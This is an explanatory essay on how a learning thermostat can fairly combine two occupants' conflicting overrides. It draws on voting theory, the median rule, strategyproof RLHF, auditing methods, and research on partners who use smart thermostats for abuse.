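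Taking turns becomes more complicated with more people. If a relative who also likes 20 °C moved in and the three of them voted every day, Ben would always lose. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) discusses methods for groups that make repeated decisions, including some that give each person a weight based on how often they have lost. If each person's weight is 1 plus their number of past losses, and ties go to the larger group, Ben wins every third day, which is his proportional share. The paper also describes dry spells, which measure how many times in a row a person can be dissatisfied. Ben's longest would be two days.

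Separate zones remove the conflict when Ana and Ben are in different rooms, but not when both are in the living room. The heating system may not allow zones either. Korus-Du and colleagues note that central and underfloor systems can offer little room-by-room correction. Heating a person instead of a room may be easier. If a heated blanket made Ben comfortable at 21 °C, that setting would suit both.

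Zones can also compete for a limited supply of heat. *Sustainable Heating with Karma* (2026) simulated several units in a research building, the KTH Live-In Lab, where the people in one unit kept opening their windows. Dividing the heat proportionally made everyone less comfortable, while dividing it with a system of credits, called karma, put most of the discomfort on the unit with the open windows. That works only if the cold air stays in one unit, but if Ana opens the living-room window, Ben gets cold too.

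The learner's remaining option is to describe what each setting would mean for each person and let them choose. *Empowering Privacy in the Connected Home* (Krämer, 2022) interviewed 34 people, followed six households for six months, and found that household members sometimes turned their expectations about shared devices into explicit rules. A thermostat could follow a rule such as "Ana chooses on weekdays" without inferring anything. But the setting that applies until the two users agree affects what they agree to. At 21.5 °C, both have something to gain from a deal, but at 20.6 °C, where they settled before, Ana is already comfortable and can wait.

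### The median rule

The median is the middle number when a set is sorted. If the setting is the median of Ana's request, Ben's request and a fixed value of 21 °C, honest requests of 20 °C from Ana and 23 °C from Ben give 21 °C. Ana can't lower the setting by asking for 16 °C, because the middle number is still 21, and asking for 22 °C would raise it to 22 °C, which is worse for her. Ben can't raise the setting by asking for 28 °C, and asking for less than 21 °C would make the room colder. Neither can gain by asking for anything but their ideal.

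In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that rules of this kind are the only ones with a certain set of desirable properties. The result concerns options on a line, such as temperatures, and single-peaked preferences, which means that each person has one ideal and likes other options less the further they lie from it on either side. It covers rules that ask people only for their ideals. Moulin looked for those that are

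- strategyproof, so that nobody ever gains by misreporting
- anonymous, so that it makes no difference who made which request
- efficient, so that no other option would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

With n people, the rules that meet all these conditions are exactly those that take the median of the n ideals and n − 1 fixed values. For Ana and Ben, there is only one fixed value to choose.

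Unfortunately, that number largely determines the result, because it becomes the setting whenever it lies between the two people's ideals. A fixed value of 21 °C makes Ana comfortable, 22 °C makes Ben comfortable, and 21.5 °C suits neither. For two people, the median rule is therefore a default that changes only if both want to move it in the same direction, and then only as far as the person requesting the smaller change asks.

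Someone therefore has to choose the default fairly, and it must not come from the overrides. If the learner reset the default each month to the average of recent settings, Ana and Ben would again have a reason to exaggerate. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel, since Ben gets 21 °C whether it mildly bothers him or keeps him awake. He can still turn the dial to warm the room for an evening. The rule only removes his reason to choose 28 °C instead of 23 °C to influence the schedule.

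### What honesty costs

Most decisions involve more than one number. A chatbot's answers can vary in length, bluntness and caution, for example, and people may disagree about each. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the people who give feedback try to steer the result.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two people and two possible actions, A and B. A is worth 0.5 to each person. B is worth 0.75 to the first person and nothing to the second. A learner that maximises the total chooses A. But if the first person pretends to dislike a feature that only the second person cares about, A seems worthless to the first person. Its apparent total falls to 0.5, and the learner switches to B. The first person's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. The same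 researchers proved that, in the worst case, a single dishonest person can destroy almost all the benefit of one existing method.

Without further assumptions about the problem, no strategyproof method (one in which nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total, where k is the number of people. The guarantee is therefore at most half for two people and a tenth for ten. The proof relies on the same kind of voting theorem that limits assistance games. The rules that theorem allows can turn out badly, for instance when the system follows one person and everyone else wants the opposite.

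The thermostat avoids this limit because temperatures lie on a line and people's preferences are single-peaked. If discomfort is the squared distance from each person's ideal, Ana and Ben's total discomfort is 5 at the median rule's 21 °C and 4.5 at 21.5 °C. Getting honest reports this way therefore raises their total discomfort by about 11%, though there would be no increase if the rule's fixed value were 21.5 °C.

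For more complicated decisions, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof. It estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the behaviour whose worst result, across all the estimates that fit the data, is best. People can still gain a little by misreporting, but quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the limit on that gain. With more people and enough comparisons from each, the result approaches the best possible total.

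These guarantees assume that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others. Much of the improvement also comes from having many people, so a household of two would not get that part. Without a fixed third value, the usual median of two numbers is their average, and each person can pull it toward what they want by exaggerating.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

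### Turns and floors

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine a lottery version of taking turns, which economists call random dictatorship. For each decision, the system picks one person at random and does what that person would want. People do best by being honest, because their requests make no difference on someone else's turn and are granted on their own. Some people can have a larger share of the turns than others, but the designer has to fix the shares in advance, because if Ana could earn extra turns by overriding more often, she would have a reason to do it.

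They also proved that ordinary pooled feedback has the same average effect as a lottery among the people who gave it, as long as the questions in training resemble those in use. If everyone's answers are perfectly consistent, nobody gains by lying. The example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, which seems to contradict this, depends on a method that estimates how strongly each person feels. People can't exaggerate their feelings when they only choose between two options. The number of answers each person gives still matters, so a lottery based on Ana and Ben's log would give Ana three turns out of four.

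Taking turns can be very wasteful when one person cares much more than the other. If Ben could not sleep at 20 °C and Ana barely noticed the difference, alternating would still keep him awake every other night. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, but it was limited in all four of their data sets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. The worst case needs a small group with very strong preferences and a majority with weak opposite ones. The researchers did not find that pattern, though a household might still have it.

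Another approach is to maximise the total benefit but set a floor below which nobody may fall. If Ana is home for 24 periods and Ben for 8, counting every period equally gives 20.75 °C, as before. A floor that lets nobody be more than a degree outside their band would raise this to 21 °C. The learner would get the same answer by counting each of Ben's periods one and a half times:

(24 × 20 + 12 × 23) / 36 = 21 °C

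Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a floor always works by giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses. Under the rules without a floor, some people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. A floor prevented this but lowered the average benefit, mainly because satisfying a small number of people made the responses worse for everyone else. In a home, a floor would also give people a reason to overstate their discomfort.

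### When the setting changes the next week's overrides

The setting a learner chooses affects the data it gets next, whatever rule it uses to choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this as a general feature of learning from people who adapt to the system.

Suppose the learner starts at the pooled average of 20.75 °C and each week moves the setting halfway towards that week's average override. Ana and Ben each override only when the setting is outside their own comfort band. When both override, Ana makes three quarters of the overrides, as in the original log.

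| Week | Setting | Who overrides | Average override | Next week's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.75 °C | Ben | 23 °C | 21.88 °C |
| 2 | 21.88 °C | Both | 20.75 °C | 21.31 °C |
| 3 | 21.31 °C | Both | 20.75 °C | 21.03 °C |
| 4 | 21.03 °C | Both | 20.75 °C | 20.89 °C |
| 5 | 20.89 °C | Ben | 23 °C | 21.95 °C |

In the first week, Ana is comfortable and leaves the thermostat alone, so the average comes entirely from Ben's overrides. That pushes the setting above her comfort band, and her more frequent overrides then pull it back down until she is comfortable again. The setting eventually repeats a four-week cycle of about 20.9, 21.95, 21.35 and 21.05 °C. Ana is comfortable for one week in each cycle, but Ben never is, because even the warmest week is just below 22 °C.

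The number of overrides is also misleading. Suppose Ana makes six overrides a week when she is uncomfortable, and Ben makes two when he is. The total is eight in most weeks but only two in the coldest week of the cycle, when Ana is comfortable and Ben is most uncomfortable.

Slower learning would reduce the swings without helping Ben. If the learner moved a tenth of the way each week, the setting would stay between about 21.0 and 21.2 °C, near the top of Ana's band. A better solution is to estimate each person's ideal temperature separately. After a week in which only Ben overrides, the learner updates its estimate for Ben and leaves its estimate for Ana unchanged. It can then apply the household's chosen rule to the two ideals, so the setting no longer depends on who overrode it that week.

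### Other ways a learner can fail

A learner that rewards persistence is fairly easy to detect. An auditor can delete half of one person's overrides at random and run it again. Without six of Ana's overrides, the pooled average rises from 20.75 to

(6 × 20 + 4 × 23) / 10 = 21.2 °C

although nothing about her preference has changed. A rule based on each person's typical setting would still use 20 and 23 °C.

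Some learners copy both sides of the contest into the schedule. If Ana often chooses 20 °C at seven and Ben often chooses 23 °C at nine, a learner that looks for repeated changes may schedule both. The schedule then switches between the two temperatures while both people are at home, and whoever dislikes a change tends to override it soon afterwards. The same schedule might suit one person who cooks at seven and rests at nine, so an auditor should check who was home and whether people override the changes.

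Overrides can become less frequent because someone has given up, as Ben did after Ana reversed his changes. Typically, one person's overrides stop while the other's continue, even though the setting has moved no closer to what the first person used to choose. Private comfort reports can show whether that person has come to like the setting or has just stopped objecting to it.

Users may also continue the dispute in ways the log doesn't record. Korus-Du and colleagues report that residents sometimes restrict other people's inputs or turn off a thermostat's learning to regain control. The professor who kept his family's choices out of the Nest's schedule is one example. An auditor should therefore record when someone adds a passcode, removes an account or turns off learning, because a lack of logged overrides after one of these changes doesn't show that people agree.

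The use of windows and portable heaters is harder to detect. Suppose Ben has set the thermostat to 23 °C and Ana opens a window instead of overriding it. The room stays well below 23 °C although the heating runs constantly, but judging by the settings alone, Ana has accepted Ben's choice. If Ben uses an electric heater instead of raising the setting, the room may be warmer than the setting, and the electricity bill goes up. Comparing the room temperature with the setting would often reveal both, though a draughty room or a faulty boiler could produce readings similar to those from an open window.

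### When someone uses the thermostat to control a partner

All the rules so far assume that each person's override reflects a wish that deserves some weight. But some people use the thermostat to frighten, punish or control a partner.

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed 17 people who support survivors of partner abuse and three survivors. They described 39 cases of abuse involving internet-connected devices. Some abusers changed the temperature or flickered the lights to disturb a partner at home, and in one case the temperature changes also raised the survivor's energy bill. Another abuser locked a survivor out of a smart thermostat by changing its code. The survivor regained control only after a judge asked for the code at a restraining order hearing.

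Most of these accounts are second-hand, and the participants all came from the American Midwest and Northeast, so the study shows that such abuse happens but not how common it is. Broader figures cover abuse through all kinds of technology. According to eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, 51% of more than 4,500 adults had experienced abuse through technology, and 37% of those said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship. NO MORE's *Lessons from the Frontline* reports that referrals to a specialist team at Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, rose by 78% between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 financial years, though some of that rise may come from greater awareness.

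The person who sets up the devices often has the most power to misuse them. Zeng, Mare and Roesner warned in *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes* that such a person could spy on others in the home or deny them access. In 2017, they interviewed 15 people, 12 of whom ran their home's devices.

A learner that treats every override as a preference could make abuse worse. Suppose someone keeps turning the heating off through an app to punish a partner who is at home. An averaging rule would make the schedule colder, and a turn-taking rule would give the abuser control on half the days. Leaving the couple to reach an agreement would be no safer, because one of them may be afraid to disagree.

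In such a home, the log may be evidence of a crime or support a request for protection, but only if it records who made each change. An interviewee told Stephenson and colleagues about a client whose partner harassed her with a smart thermostat. The client had no proof that he did it, although nobody else controlled the thermostat. Devices often don't show which account changed the temperature, and someone who shares a device can sometimes delete its records. A learner that keeps only a tidied schedule would also lose evidence. For example, the Nest patent's grouping rule would turn several rapid changes into one setpoint.

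A detailed log can also help the abuser. In several of the cases Stephenson and colleagues collected, abusers used records from alarms, garage doors or motion-activated lights to see when a partner left or came home. An abuser could use a thermostat log that shows who is at home in the same way. Letting each person download the original record without notifying the others, and letting no one delete it, could reduce both risks. This could still be dangerous for someone whose partner checks their phone.

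Even good records may not be enough. *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin* (Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found it fairly common for a judge to decide at the end of a case that the abuse did not meet the legal definition. Some participants in the earlier study said that a restraining order could remove an abuser from the home without explicitly requiring them to give up control of the devices in it. One survivor could not unlink a video doorbell without the partner's password.

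An auditor shouldn't try to diagnose abuse from a log, because changes made from outside the house might come from an abuser or from someone warming the house for a partner. But a manufacturer can let an affected person remove another user's access without that user's password, and explain beforehand that the other user may notice. Stephenson and colleagues warn that an abuser who notices such a change may retaliate, so the person at risk needs to decide when to make it.

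### Checking the result

An auditor can start by scoring, separately for each person, how well the learner predicts overrides it was not trained on. A learner that always predicts 20 °C gets 12 of the 16 overrides right, or 75%. But it gets all of Ana's right and all of Ben's wrong, so the average of their individual scores is only 50%. The auditor should hold back whole weeks from training, because the overrides in a contest depend on one another. A learner trained on Ana's change to 20 °C can more easily predict Ben's reversal ten minutes later.

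Honest people and people who exaggerate can choose the same settings, so the learner can predict contested overrides accurately even if it is wrong about people's ideal settings. The auditor should therefore also test the learner on days when one person is away, and keep some of those days out of its training data.

The next comparison is with private comfort reports. Korus-Du and colleagues stress that an accurate prediction is only an intermediate result. The heating must also respond, the room must reach the intended temperature, and the people in it must be comfortable. If Ben reports feeling cold at a setting of 22 °C, the learner may be wrong about his comfort band, or the room may have reached only 20.5 °C. A thermometer near his chair would help show which. It is better not to use these reports to choose the setting as well, since people would then have a reason to exaggerate.

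Finally, the auditor should track the worse-off person's discomfort as well as the number of overrides. The table compares three possible fortnights with both people at home. Its discomfort figures are for the scheduled setting, and it assumes that Ana and Ben would each make three overrides if the setting alternated daily between 21 and 22 °C.

| Arrangement | Overrides | Worse-off person's average distance outside band | Longest run of days outside band |
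|---|---|---|---|
| Ben has given up and the setting stays at 20 °C | 0 | 2 °C | 14 |
| The learner that moves halfway each week (average over its cycle) | 13 | 0.7 °C | 14 |
| The setting alternates between 21 and 22 °C | 6 | 0.5 °C | 1 |

The arrangement in which Ben has given up scores best on override count but worst on discomfort, and Ben doesn't have a single comfortable day. The last column is a version of the dry spell from perpetual voting. It also shows the problem with the weekly learner, which is hard to see from its fairly low average discomfort.

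Comparing results before and after a change can still mislead. If Ana and Ben tried alternating settings in October and a constant 21.5 °C in January, cold weather might account for any difference. They could instead draw lots each week to decide which arrangement to use, and continue for a whole heating season. If Ben's private reports get worse under one arrangement, they should stop using it, even if nobody has touched the thermostat.
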